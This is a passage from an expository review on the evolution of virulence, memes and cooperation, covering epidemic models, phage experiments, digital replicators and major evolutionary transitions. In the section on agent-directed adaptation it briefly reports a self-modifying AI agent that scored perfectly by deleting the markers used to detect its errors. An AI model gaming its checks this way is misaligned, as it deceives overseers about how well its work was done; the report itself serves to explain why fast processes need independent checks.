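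The remaining term, *q*, measures how much strains differ from one another. If they hardly differ, selection changes average virulence slowly, and an epidemic may end before virulence has risen much. If they differ more, average virulence should rise early in the epidemic and then fall. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and tests, describes this as the consensus among theorists. *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics* (Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues, 2013) reports the same pattern in viruses that infect bacteria.

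### Copying speed and correction speed

If both types spread twice as fast, so that β becomes 0.4 and 1.0, while infections end at the same rates, the crossover drops from 2/3 to 1/3. The aggressive type therefore outgrows the mild type until far fewer uninfected hosts are left. It peaks at about 70% of hosts instead of 41%, and its greatest lead is about 27 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. The mild type still wins, overtaking the aggressive type a little after time 70, only slightly later than before.

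Day and Proulx similarly found that multiplying every strain's transmission by the same factor raises average virulence temporarily. Faster transmission at first favours more virulent strains, but uninfected hosts then become scarce and average virulence falls again. Earlier theory had predicted no effect on virulence, which they showed is true only in the long run.

If β and μ both double, the crossover stays at 2/3 and the aggressive type still peaks at 41%, but everything happens in half the time. So anyone who claims that the internet favours aggressive ideas because it spreads them faster also needs to estimate how much faster people now give up bad ideas.

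When ideas spread faster, people may well give up harmful ones faster too. Heylighen, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, points out that a harmful idea can lose followers without killing anyone, because people can see or hear about the trouble it caused others. News of that trouble can travel through the same channels as the idea, but whether it travels as fast is a factual question that can't be settled from the models.

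The effect of correction also depends on which ideas it removes. Suppose a general remedy adds 0.1 to μ for both types. The mild type then needs 75% of hosts to be uninfected, while the aggressive type needs only 70%, so the aggressive type wins in the long run. Removing both types at the same extra rate hurts the slow spreader more because it depends on keeping its hosts for a long time. If the remedy adds 0.1 only to the aggressive type's μ, that type's early growth rate falls to 0.15, the same as the mild type's, and it never gains a lead. Similarly, in Day and Proulx's model, faster recovery from every strain selects for higher virulence because it returns hosts to the uninfected pool. Distrust of everything one reads might likewise favour aggressive ideas over mild ones.

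### When one infection doesn't keep out another

In Bremermann and Thieme's model, the mild type's success depends on complete cross-immunity, meaning that a host infected with one strain can't catch another, even after recovering. That assumption is doubtful for many diseases and even more doubtful for ideas. Without cross-immunity, a strain that does little harm to its host may only benefit a competing strain that infects the same host later.

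In the example, the mild type settles at 75% of hosts, leaving 25% uninfected. Suppose the aggressive type can also take over hosts from the mild type, at a fraction *k* of the rate at which it infects uninfected hosts. Its growth rate is then 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.75*k*) − 0.25, which is positive if *k* is greater than 1/3. So it can invade even if mild carriers are quite resistant.

People change their minds and hold several ideas at once, so complete cross-immunity is a poor description of most memes. It might hold roughly for a strict religion whose members won't listen to missionaries from another. Frozen Evolution, which draws on a textbook by the biologist J. Flegr, argues that a habit that ruins people quickly, such as taking hard drugs, can still spread if they were likely to pick up some other harmful habit anyway.

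### Leaving a cheat before others copy him

Copying speed can also decide whether cooperators survive among defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player who cooperates loses 1 and her partner gains 3. A cooperator with ten cooperative partners therefore earns 20 per round. If she starts defecting, she earns 30, and anyone who compares payoffs will want to copy her.

But suppose one partner leaves her after each round and nobody replaces them. After three have left she earns 21, and after four she earns 18, less than she got by cooperating. Defection spreads if, within the first three rounds, people copy whoever is doing best, but if they copy more slowly, they see a defector with few partners and a low income.

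Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and Tom Lenaerts studied this race in a 2006 paper, "Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties". In their simulation, players in a network play with their neighbours. Sometimes a player compares payoffs with a neighbour and may copy the neighbour's strategy. At other times a player linked to a defector tries to drop that link and connect to one of the defector's other neighbours. The outcome depends mainly on the ratio of partner changes to strategy changes. Defectors take over when the ratio is low, and cooperators take over when it is above some critical value.

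This produces assortment without requiring relatives or long memories, but people must be able to recognise a defector and have somewhere else to go. A person who can't leave an employer or a village gets no protection from it, however slowly strategies spread. It also doesn't help much if a defector can easily find new victims, as a fraudster can by changing names.

### When slow evolution is an advantage

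Evolving fast is not always good for a species. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed this in 2003 with a model of two species that benefit from each other but can have conflicting interests in how the benefit is shared. They called this the Red King effect, in contrast to the Red Queen effect, in which each species must keep evolving just to keep up with the other.

In a version of such a game with invented payoffs, members of two groups meet in pairs, one from each group, and each is either generous or demanding. Two generous partners get 3 each. If only one is demanding, that one gets 4 and the generous one gets 2. Two demanding partners get nothing. If *b* is the share of the other group that is generous, a generous individual averages 2 + *b* and a demanding one averages 4*b*. Generous individuals therefore average more than demanding ones when *b* is below 2/3, and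 less when it is above.

Suppose half the members of each group start out generous, and one group evolves ten times as fast as the other. Generosity increases in both, but the fast group passes 2/3 first. From then on, members of the slow group do better by demanding, while the fast group keeps becoming more generous because the slow group is still below 2/3. In the end, members of the slow group get 4 per meeting and members of the fast group get 2. The slow group gains because it didn't adapt in time, much as a negotiator can gain by being unable to change an offer.

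The result depends on the starting point. If both groups start 90% generous, members of both do better by demanding, and the fast group becomes demanding first and ends up with a payoff of 4. With these payoffs and random starting points, both groups start less than 2/3 generous in four out of nine cases and more than 2/3 generous in one out of nine, so slowness helps more often than speed. Different payoffs could reverse that.

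This effect arises between a fast replicator and a slow one only when both lose badly if neither gives way. A virus that simply exploits its host has no such reason to give way. But the effect weakens Heylighen's general expectation that memes will beat genes because they evolve faster. When a fast-changing idea and a slow-changing institution need each other, the institution may get the better terms.

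### Searching quickly for the wrong thing

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population could adjust to a change in its surroundings. In the paper's model, everyone chooses between two actions, and only one allows reproduction in each generation. A lineage that always chose the same action would eventually die out, and a lineage grows fastest when the share of its members choosing each action equals the chance that the action will succeed.

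In their numerical example, the chance that one of the actions succeeds jumps from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already chooses it 60% of the time, and the rest choose it 40% of the time. Lo and Zhao calculate how many generations it takes to eliminate 99% of the growth the population is losing through bad choices:

| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Natural selection alone ("Darwinian") | 145 |
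| Also passing on what individuals learn ("Lamarckian") | 22 |
| Also generating and testing one variant per generation ("agent-directed") | 6.2 |
| The same with ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Natural selection is slow here mainly because well-adapted individuals start out rare. The model has no mutation, so natural selection couldn't produce any adaptation without them. The ranking of long-run speeds is guaranteed only if learning closes enough of the gap between current and ideal behaviour in each generation. In this example, it must close more than 7.8%, and Lo and Zhao assume 10%.

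The agent-directed process also needs an evaluator to choose the best variant. If the evaluator measures the wrong thing, the search optimises the lineage for that just as quickly, and testing more variants speeds this up, while measured performance keeps improving. Lo and Zhao describe an experiment with self-modifying AI agents in which one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect its errors.

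Natural selection still works against the mistake, because it depends on who actually reproduces, but it can be very slow. Suppose the evaluator's target in the numerical example is 55% instead of the correct 60%. By Lo and Zhao's formula, individuals with the correct behaviour multiply only about 0.5% faster per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, they would need about 1,800 generations to become half the population, whereas the search came close to the wrong target in about six.

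Selection removes a small error so slowly because the error reduces fitness only slightly in each generation. In this model, the lineage with the wrong target also doesn't harm others. The result supports a narrower point than the epidemic models do, namely that a fast process needs an independent check and that natural selection may be far too slow to provide one.

### Ideas from parents and ideas from strangers

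A parasite that passes only from parent to offspring depends on its host's reproduction, and in Day and Proulx's model it evolves towards harmlessness. Adding some vertical transmission to a parasite that spreads horizontally also lowers virulence in the long run, at least when infection doesn't reduce the host's fertility. This is because some hosts are then born infected, which leaves fewer uninfected hosts for an aggressive strain to infect.

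Frozen Evolution applies the same reasoning to memes. It predicts that memes children learn from their parents will be mostly harmless to the people who hold them, and that memes spread across many cultures by the press and television will be the most dangerous. It adds that harmful memes should do better where war or disease has shortened people's lives, since the death of a follower who would have died soon anyway is a smaller loss to the meme. The logic is sound, but attributing the decline in aggression after 1950 to longer lives is speculative.

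The distinction also resembles that between repeated and one-off dealings. A family religion and its followers are tied together for generations, like two players who expect many more rounds, while a salesman passing through town can profit from a single sale that is bad for the buyer. On this view, big cities, mass media and trade with strangers should weaken social capital, roughly the trust that people in a group have in one another. The political scientist Robert Putnam documented a long decline in American social capital in *Bowling Alone* (2000), which coincided with the spread of television.

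But many good things spread horizontally, including scientific knowledge and most useful inventions. The economist Samuel Bowles argues in *The Moral Economy* that societies with free markets tend to have more social capital. Markets might not be the cause, since people who already trust each other find it easier to build markets, and rich people can better afford to take a chance on strangers. Even so, the correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that horizontal contact is generally harmful.

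Whether people can check what they are getting seems to make the difference. A buyer who can read a seller's reviews, or sue over a broken contract, has some of the protection that a long relationship would have given. A student can look for teachers whose earlier students did well. These checks can fail if somebody learns to fake the signs of quality people look for. They also work only if people use them before passing something on, and checking takes longer than copying.

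Vertical transmission doesn't guarantee good memes either. It ties a meme's success to how many descendants its followers have, not how well they live. A tradition that pushes girls into early marriage could therefore be very successful. Vertical transmission also doesn't select against memes that harm outsiders.

### Does conformity protect cooperation?

Heylighen's more hopeful argument, also on the Principia Cybernetica Web, is that people learn from the whole group around them. A child gets genes from two parents but may get an idea of fairness from fifty people. If most of them cooperate, an occasional selfish example will have little influence, and people may shun anyone who follows it. He concludes that it will be very hard for selfish memes to invade a cooperative group.

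To see how strong this effect can be, suppose everyone looks at three random people and does what most of them do. If the share of cooperators is *x*, the share after one round is 3*x*² − 2*x*³. One round raises the share from 90% to 97.2% but lowers it from 10% to 2.8%, because whichever behaviour is already more common spreads. Conformity can therefore stabilise almost any behaviour, as punishment can in Boyd and Richerson's model.

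Conformity slows the spread of new ideas, which gives people time to notice that one is harmful. But it delays useful ideas equally, and if an aggressive idea still spreads to more than half the population, conformity will help to keep it there. Heylighen expects groups to settle on a rule of cooperating with members and defecting against everyone else, since meetings with other groups are usually one-off. He thinks the group will gradually widen to include all of humanity, but he offers no model of why it should widen that far.

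An idea can strengthen its hosts and still be aggressive. A doctrine that helped its followers conquer and enslave their neighbours would strengthen them for as long as the conquests lasted. This weakens the case for optimism in another hopeful view, that ideas which strengthen their hosts must win eventually because ideas need hosts and strong hosts beat weak ones. Violent political movements do often grow quickly and then collapse, which fits the epidemic model quite well.

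### When the lead isn't temporary

In the original epidemic example, the aggressive type has fewer hosts than the mild one from about time 68. By then the aggressive type has lost about four times as many hosts as the population contains at any one moment. These losses may not matter much if they are people who stopped believing a rumour. If they are deaths, the mild type's later success does not reverse them. Nor would it reverse the burning of a library or a nuclear war, so a temporary period of dominance can have permanent effects.

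The example also assumes that a new host always replaces a lost one. Otherwise, an aggressive replicator might destroy the population before the mild one could recover. Selection wouldn't prevent this because, as the biologist George Williams wrote in 1966, it "is not a mechanism that can anticipate possible extinction" (quoted in Ebert and Bull, 2008). Parasites that need crowded hosts tend to run out of victims before they have killed everybody. A replicator that can still find hosts when few are left, as an idea can through broadcasting, is less limited in this way. The mild type could also disappear by chance while it is rare, and then it couldn't take over.

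Finally, the supply of uninfected hosts may never run low. If their share stayed at 80%, the aggressive type would grow faster indefinitely, at 0.15 compared with 0.11 for the mild one. Rapid population growth could maintain that share, as could a steady stream of new media whose users haven't yet learned what to distrust.

New variants can do the same thing in an old population. Bull and Ebert point out that a parasite that escapes its hosts' immunity can infect recovered hosts as well as those never infected, so it may spread even if it is far more virulent than the type that would win in the long run. Evolution would then start to reduce its virulence, but another variant might arrive first. Bull and Ebert also note that the deadliest epidemics leave few survivors to reinfect, which delays the next invasion. Ideas seldom kill most of their followers, so that delay would usually be short.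 A population could therefore spend most of its time under one aggressive idea or another, even though each soon declined.

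## Laboratory evolution of living and digital replicators

Phages (viruses that infect bacteria) can go through hundreds of generations in a few weeks, and experimenters can freeze samples and later compete descendants against their ancestors. This makes phages well suited to testing the models' predictions about cheats and fast spreaders. But the experimenter controls almost everything about how the phages replicate, so a result may hold only under the conditions of that experiment.

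### Selecting for speed alone

The simplest of these experiments had no host. The phage Qβ carries its genes as RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and an enzyme called a replicase copies them. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put Qβ RNA in a test tube with the replicase and the raw materials for new RNA. They wanted to know what would happen to the RNA molecules if "the only demand made on them is the Biblical ...". After 20 minutes they moved 8% of the mixture to a new tube with fresh enzyme, then repeated this 74 times. They gradually cut the waiting time to 5 minutes, which favoured the molecules that finished copying first.

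By the end, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. It used up raw material 2.6 times as fast as the original, and because each molecule was shorter, new molecules appeared about 15 times as fast. Random fragments of Qβ RNA can't be copied in full, so the short version must have kept whatever the enzyme needs to recognise.

After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced any RNA that could start an infection. Selection for speed had turned a virus that kills bacteria into a molecule that couldn't harm them. Selection for fast copying therefore favours aggression only where harming a host helps a replicator make copies, and the test tube contained no host. The RNA could do without most of its genes because the experimenters kept supplying the enzyme that copied it. The paper describes a single series of transfers, so it doesn't show how repeatable the outcome was.

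### Cheating inside a cell

In a living cell, another virus can supply what a shortened one lacks. *Social Bacteriophages*, a review, describes an early experiment in which researchers grew the phage f1 with many viruses per bacterium. Mutants missing more than 70% of their genes quickly accumulated. They could multiply only in cells that also contained a complete virus, so they could never entirely replace the complete viruses.

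Paul Turner and Lin Chao found a cheat without that limitation. They worked with Φ6, another phage, and *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) reviews their results. Three populations evolved with five viruses for every bacterium, and three with one virus for every 500 bacteria. Assuming viruses land on bacteria at random, about 97% of infected cells in the crowded populations held two or more viruses, compared with 0.1% in the sparse ones. After 250 generations, the sparse populations had become better at growing both in shared cells and alone. The crowded populations had improved only in shared cells, and they did poorly when each virus had a cell to itself.

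In 1999 Turner and Chao worked out the payoffs for ΦH2, a virus taken from one of the crowded populations. They set the fitness of the ancestor among its own kind at 1, which gives the following fitness for the virus named on the left:

| | Shares cells with the ancestor | Shares cells with ΦH2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1 | 0.65 |
| ΦH2 | 1.99 | 0.83 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because ΦH2 does better than the ancestor whichever type it shares a cell with, but a population of ΦH2 reproduces 17% less well than a population of ancestors. According to Evolution textbook's *Experimental Demonstration of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Turner and Chao measured the 0.83 by letting each type enter bacteria separately before mixing the infected cells. They calculated the 0.65 from the 0.83 and ΦH2's estimated advantage when nearly all the viruses around it are also ΦH2.

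The payoffs also show how much assortment would be needed to protect the ancestor. Suppose two viruses meet in each infection, and each virus is paired with its own type with probability *r* and otherwise with a virus drawn at random. A rare ΦH2 among ancestors then averages 0.83*r* + 1.99(1 − *r*), which is below the ancestors' payoff of 1 only if *r* is above about 0.85. A rare ancestor among ΦH2 averages *r* + 0.65(1 − *r*), which is above ΦH2's payoff of 0.83 if *r* is above about 0.51. Between those two values of *r*, both types persist.

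Payoffs can also evolve, which destroyed cooperation in Stewart and Plotkin's model but helped it in Φ6. *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* describes an experiment in which researchers grew the ancestor so that each virus had a cell to itself, then tested its descendants against selfish viruses. The new payoffs implied that the two types would coexist.

How ΦH2 cheats is uncertain. Singhal and colleagues suggest that it may get its genes into more than its share of the protein shells that the viruses in a cell build, but no experiment has confirmed this. The payoffs also describe a single virus, whose victims are other viruses. On its own, ΦH2 produces fewer offspring per bacterium than its ancestor does, so a virus can cheat its rivals without exploiting the host harder.

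### Inheritance against infection

Other experiments changed how a virus reaches its next host. Phages like f1 slow the growth of the bacterium they infect without killing it, pass to its daughter cells when it divides, and can also infect new cells. In 1991 James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice compared populations in which such phages could only be inherited with populations in which they could also spread by infection. The advantage went to phages that were good for their hosts when inheritance was the only route, and to less helpful ones when infection was possible.

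*Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* notes that the phages in those experiments carried genes for antibiotic resistance, so they could benefit their hosts from the start. The result therefore shows that inheritance can favour a parasite that is already helpful, but does not show that it can make a useless one helpful.

In *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999) made f1 alternate between the two routes. The phages had to infect new hosts at fixed intervals and could only be inherited in between. The periods of inheritance were eight times as long in one treatment as in the other. Phages that had to infect new hosts more often evolved to produce more virus and do more harm. Models of virulence usually assume this trade-off, although the disadvantage of virulence for f1 is that its hosts grow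 more slowly, not that they die.

### A virulent phage's early lead

Berngruber and colleagues' experiment with the phage λ is the most direct biological test of the claim about speed. When λ enters a bacterium, it can copy itself and burst the cell, or insert its genes into the bacterium's DNA and lie dormant, passing to both daughter cells at each division. The mutant λcI857 has a single mutation in the gene that controls which of these happens, and it bursts cells more often. It therefore spreads mostly by infection, while the ordinary strain spreads mostly by inheritance.

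The experimenters grew bacteria in eight small vessels with a constant flow of fresh nutrients. They started with equal numbers of two strains of a virus, one virulent and one mild. At the start, about 1% of the bacteria carried the virus in four vessels, and nearly all did in the other four. Where the virus started rare, it reached almost every bacterium within about ten hours. In those vessels, the virulent strain's share of the virus grew for the first seven hours and then began to shrink. Where nearly all the bacteria already carried the virus, the virulent strain's share shrank from the beginning. In a second experiment with six larger vessels, the virulent strain peaked at a lower level when more bacteria carried the virus at the start.

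Every vessel held the same two strains, so the supply of uninfected hosts must explain the difference. This strongly supports the mechanism in the epidemic models, though the 2013 comparison tested the direction of the changes rather than their size. Benhamou, Blanquart and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics: from theory to experimental evolution and back*, later fitted a model to the same data. The original model treated bursting as instantaneous and did not match the early changes among infected cells. Adding a delay between infection and bursting greatly improved the fit.

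One infection with the virulent strain leads to an estimated 2.20 new ones when all other cells are uninfected, compared with 1.48 for the mild strain. By Bremermann and Thieme's theorem, the virulent strain should therefore have won in the long run. The theorem doesn't apply here because dormant λ is also copied when its host cell divides, which doesn't require uninfected hosts. The mild strain goes dormant in about 35% of the cells it enters and the virulent one in about 3%, so the mild strain has the advantage once no uninfected cells are left.

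The virulent strain declined much more slowly than it had risen. Once nearly all the bacteria carried the virus, the ratio of virulent to mild infections fell by a little under 1% an hour, according to the fitted model. At that rate the ratio takes about three days to halve, and the experiment lasted at most 60 hours. The estimate is rough, but it means that the virulent strain's disappearance was predicted rather than observed.

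The virulent strain was also more common among free viruses than among those inside cells. Late in the experiment, the ratio of virulent to mild viruses was about 4.6 times as high outside cells as inside them, so counting only the free viruses would have greatly overestimated how many hosts the virulent strain had infected.

The experiment didn't vary how fast both strains spread, so it didn't test whether faster copying makes the lead bigger. It also had two features that favour the mild strain in the end. A dormant λ protects its host from infection by another λ, and the experimenters didn't add a steady stream of uninfected bacteria. After 40 hours, resistant bacteria spread in five of the six larger vessels, so the experiment was a simple contest between two strains only in its early part.

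### Breeding whole cages

The geneticist William Muir bred hens by selecting whole families, whereas the phage experiments changed how individual viruses met each other or their hosts. Hens crowded into a cage can injure and kill one another by pecking, so a breeder who picks the best individual layers may pick some that did well at their cage-mates' expense. Muir (1996), in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages*, housed each father's daughters together and kept or rejected them as a group according to how the group did. The programme started in 1982 with White Leghorns, a common egg-laying breed.

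Muir reports that annual deaths in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. In a cage of twelve, about four hens would have survived the year at the earlier rate and about eleven at the later one. Egg production also rose, as one would expect, since hens that survive the year have longer to lay. Craig and Muir (1996) explain in a companion paper on the hens' behaviour that the selection was for both survival and egg production.

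The speed of the change shows how much strong selection between groups can achieve. But hens with the same father are at least half-sisters, so the result can't separate group selection from kin selection. Muir also removed most of the difficulty that groups face in nature, where few reliably live or die as a unit. Whether a hen bred depended on how her whole cage did, so a bully gained nothing by laying more eggs than her sisters.

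### Parasites in computer memory

Computer programs can also copy themselves, and researchers can inspect their complete code. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for memory and processor time. He wrote the first of these programs, which copied itself and was 80 instructions long, and let random errors alter its descendants. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that both parasitism and symbiosis appeared.

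A typical parasite in Tierra had only 45 instructions. It had lost the part that does the copying and ran a neighbour's copying instructions. Like the shortened f1 viruses, these parasites could not survive without complete programs nearby. Then programs that resisted the parasites evolved, followed by hyperparasites, which exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's code, the code took over the parasite's processor time and used it to copy the hyperparasite.

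Ray reported that the hyperparasites drove out the parasites, which left a population of close relatives. Programs that could reproduce only with the help of similar neighbours then spread, until a new kind of cheat invaded them. Cooperation therefore arose when most neighbours were kin, as Hamilton's rule would suggest.

More recently, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested in *Computational Life* whether replicators can appear without anyone writing the first one. They filled a simulated environment with random programs that could rewrite themselves and each other. In the best-known version, two short programs join end to end, run as one, and then separate. The researchers never scored the programs or rewarded copying, but self-replicators tended to appear, even without random mutations.

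Interaction may not fully explain how the self-replicators arose. *BFF* (2026), a later study of the same kind of program, credits a colleague in its acknowledgements with pointing out that randomness quickly finds self-replicators. The computer scientist John Koza had also found some by random search.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report increasingly complex dynamics after replicators appear, but complexity alone doesn't show whether parasites or mergers are producing it. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares their system with the "symbioorganisms" of Nils Barricelli, who ran some of the first computer experiments on evolution in the 1950s. Symbioorganisms were self-copying structures that emerged from populations of simple interacting elements, and Barricelli saw them as a form of symbiosis.

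Such a merger is cooperation in a limited sense. Because the merged elements can be copied only together, selection can favour combinations that work well as a unit. This does not make the unit harmless to others, and a merged replicator may fill the memory as aggressively as a single one. On present evidence, both parasites and mergers can arise after digital replicators appear, and nobody has shown that mergers usually win.

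### Who controls the copying

Whoever sets the conditions strongly influences which replicators succeed. When Spiegelman's group repeated the Qβ procedure with the same RNA and enzyme but added a small amount of ethidium bromide, a chemical that interferes with RNA copying, the RNA evolved differently, becoming resistant to the chemical. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that this took 25 transfers and three small mutations.

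Experimenters can set the conditions, however, without controlling what evolves. Turner and Chao crowded their viruses together to test whether exchanging genes would help them adapt faster. Crowding allowed this exchange, but it also favoured viruses that exploited others in the same cell, and those viruses evolved. Muir came closer to getting what he wanted because he selected directly for the survival and egg production of whole cages. A breeder who selected individual hens for the number of eggs they laid might think she was pursuing the same goal but end up with more aggressive birds.

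Replicators can also change the conditions they evolve in, as λ does by using up uninfected bacteria. λ is more likely to go dormant when many viruses enter the same cell, which usually means that uninfected cells are running out. Berngruber and colleagues suggest that this flexibility may be an adaptation to the course of an epidemic. In Tierra, Ray fixed the rules of the simulated computer, but the programs a newcomer would meet depended on what had already evolved.

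None of these experiments shows that cooperation would last after the experimenter stopped protecting it. The Φ6 payoffs suggest that it often wouldn't. An ancestral population kept at one virus per 500 bacteria is almost free of cheating, but if someone then crowded the viruses together, a single ΦH2 would start with nearly twice the fitness of the viruses around it. The cooperators that evolved in the later experiment could persist alongside the cheats, but wouldn't eliminate them.

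## How cooperation has lasted in organisms and shared institutions

Cells have cooperated in animal bodies for more than half a billion years without an experimenter to protect that cooperation. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, and almost none of them leave descendants that outlive it, although their distant ancestors were single cells that reproduced independently. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes how such larger units arose. After a major transition, replicators that once reproduced independently can reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and some insects into colonies whose workers mostly don't breed.

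These transitions were not bound to happen. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, say there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, call something a transition only if the parts can no longer replicate alone and there is very little conflict between them. Most cooperative groups don't meet both conditions. The amoebas of a slime mould, for example, can live separately for many generations, and they conflict enough for cheats to evolve.

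### Starting again from one cell

Almost every animal begins as a single fertilised egg, so its cells start out genetically identical. By Hamilton's rule, selection therefore favours a cell giving up its own reproduction whenever this adds more to the other cells' reproduction than the cell loses. Slime moulds instead form from cells that gather from their surroundings, and a strain that contributes less than its share to the stalk gets more of the spores. West and colleagues report that bodies whose cells can't live alone have evolved only in lineages where cells stay together after dividing.

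Starting each body from one cell also limits how long a cheating mutation can last. A mutant cell that multiplies in a way that harms the body usually dies with it. If the mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the next body carries it, so the mutants have no cooperating cells to exploit.

The insect equivalent is a colony founded by one female who mates with one male for life. Her daughters are, on average, as closely related to their full siblings as they would be to their own offspring (1/2 in both cases), so selection favours staying to help if it produces even slightly more young than leaving would. But Bourke (2023) points out in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that a family still has more potential for conflict than a clone. If a worker replaces her mother as queen, she loses nothing, because the colony then raises her offspring instead of her equally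 related siblings. Her sisters do lose, because they are less closely related to nieces and nephews than to siblings.

### Fair meiosis and genes that break it

Most genes in an animal come in two copies, one from each parent. In meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, each copy normally has an even chance of getting into each egg or sperm. A gene that can't improve those odds can leave more copies only by helping the whole animal have more offspring. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, credits the biologist Egbert Leigh with seeing in 1971 that this fairness unites the interests of the genes.

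Some genes improve their odds of being inherited, which biologists call meiotic drive. House mice can carry a block of genes called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it. A male with one copy often passes it to more than 90% of his offspring, but males with two copies are sterile.

Suppose that carriers of a driving gene, male or female, pass it to 90% of their offspring instead of 50%. While the gene is rare, it spreads if 0.9 times a carrier's number of offspring is more than 0.5 times a non-carrier's. It can spread even if carriers have 40% fewer offspring, since 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is more than 0.5.

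Genes on the other chromosomes don't get this advantage. They still have an even chance of reaching each offspring, but there are fewer offspring, so a mutation that suppresses the drive can spread. Leigh compared the result to a "parliament of genes" in which the majority stops a few from benefiting at everyone's expense. Suppression doesn't always succeed, however, since t haplotypes have probably been in mice for more than a million years.

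Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from bacteria that an ancestral cell took in, so relatedness can't explain their cooperation with the rest of the cell. In most species they come from only one parent, which keeps unrelated mitochondria from competing inside the same cell. But this creates a different conflict. Plant mitochondria usually pass through seeds and not pollen, and some carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen.

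### Separate reproductive cells and specialised workers

Many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm early in development. A mutant liver cell may multiply, but its descendants can't get into the next generation. The biologist Leo Buss argued in 1987 that this separation of the germ line was crucial because mutations arise often enough to make the cells of one body compete. Maynard Smith replied that new mutations are too rare for that, and that growing each body from a single cell is enough to prevent such competition. Plants give his view some support, since they form their reproductive cells late, from tissue that has already grown leaves and stems, and large plants have lasted for hundreds of millions of years. However, plant cells have rigid walls and can't migrate through the body, so plants don't settle whether animals need a separate germ line.

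Division of labour keeps the parts together by making them depend on each other. Some cyanobacteria live as chains of cells that need both sunlight and nitrogen. Photosynthesis produces oxygen, which destroys the enzyme that captures nitrogen, so some cells specialise in photosynthesis and others in capturing nitrogen.

West and colleagues explain that specialising is more efficient when each extra unit of effort a cell puts into a task adds more output than the last. Take two cells with one unit of effort each and two tasks to do. If output is the square of effort, two cells that split their effort equally make a total of 0.5 units of each product, while two specialists make 1. If output is the square root of effort, the generalists make about 1.4 units of each and the specialists still make only 1.

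A division of labour can also break down when individuals choose their own roles. In *Melipona* bees, a larva that becomes a queen rather than a worker can have offspring of her own instead of leaving that chance to a sister. According to West and colleagues, between 5% and 14% of individuals compete to become queens, far more than the colony needs.

### Policing in the hive

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Whether other workers should tolerate those eggs depends on how many males the queen mated with. By Frank's measure, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2, and her relatedness to other workers' sons is

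1/4 + 1/(2*n*)

where *n* is the number of males the queen mated with, if all of them fathered equal numbers of workers. With one mate this comes to 3/4, so workers should prefer their sisters' sons to the queen's. With two it is 1/2, and with ten it is 0.3. Honeybee queens mate with between 10 and 20 males, so a worker passes on more of her genes if she destroys other workers' eggs and leaves the queen's.

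Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher tested this in 1989. According to lecture slides from the University of Sussex, they moved queen-laid and worker-laid eggs into cells for raising males, then put the comb into another hive. An hour later, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone and queen-laid eggs remained. Only about one male honeybee in a thousand is a worker's son. By contrast, *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that workers produce about 85% of males in that species. Its queens mate only once or twice, so relatedness gives workers little reason to police each other.

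Relatedness may not fully explain policing. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) summarises evidence that workers also police because the colony becomes less efficient when workers lay eggs. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared honeybees and nine species of wasp. Fewer workers laid eggs in species with more thorough policing, and more did in species with closer family ties, as Milius reported in *Science News*. Among these species, policing seems to limit egg-laying by workers more than kinship does, though ten species is a small sample.

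A model by the biologist Steven Frank helps to explain that pattern. Individuals can compete for a larger share of their group's resources, but competition reduces the total. Without policing, they compete until the group produces only a fraction *r* of what it could, where *r* is an individual's relatedness to its group, itself included. Policing can then spread from nothing if

*r* < 1 − *c*

where *c* is the fraction of its own fitness that an individual would lose by policing fully. In a group of four unrelated individuals, *r* is 1/4. Competition destroys three-quarters of the possible output, and policing pays even if *c* is as high as 0.7. If *r* is 0.9, little is lost to competition, and policing pays only if *c* is below 0.1.

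### Kinship or enforcement

Biologists disagree about how much of this enforcement the major transitions needed. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, asks why parasites, which take from the group and give nothing back, didn't ruin the first cells. He concludes that restraint among relatives isn't enough for increasingly complex societies, which require mutual policing. West and colleagues think complex bodies and colonies arose only where relatedness left little conflict to suppress, so enforcement played a limited role except in bees, wasps and ants.

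The two views are easier to reconcile if they describe different stages. Bourke agrees that the first multicellular bodies had no internal conflict, but notes that their cells had inherited solutions to earlier conflicts, including the suppression of driving genes. Conflict could also return as bodies grew. Honeybees' ancestors formed colonies when queens had a single mate. Multiple mating, which makes policing worthwhile, came later. Kinship probably started most of these groups, while enforcement helped preserve some of them after their members' interests began to diverge.

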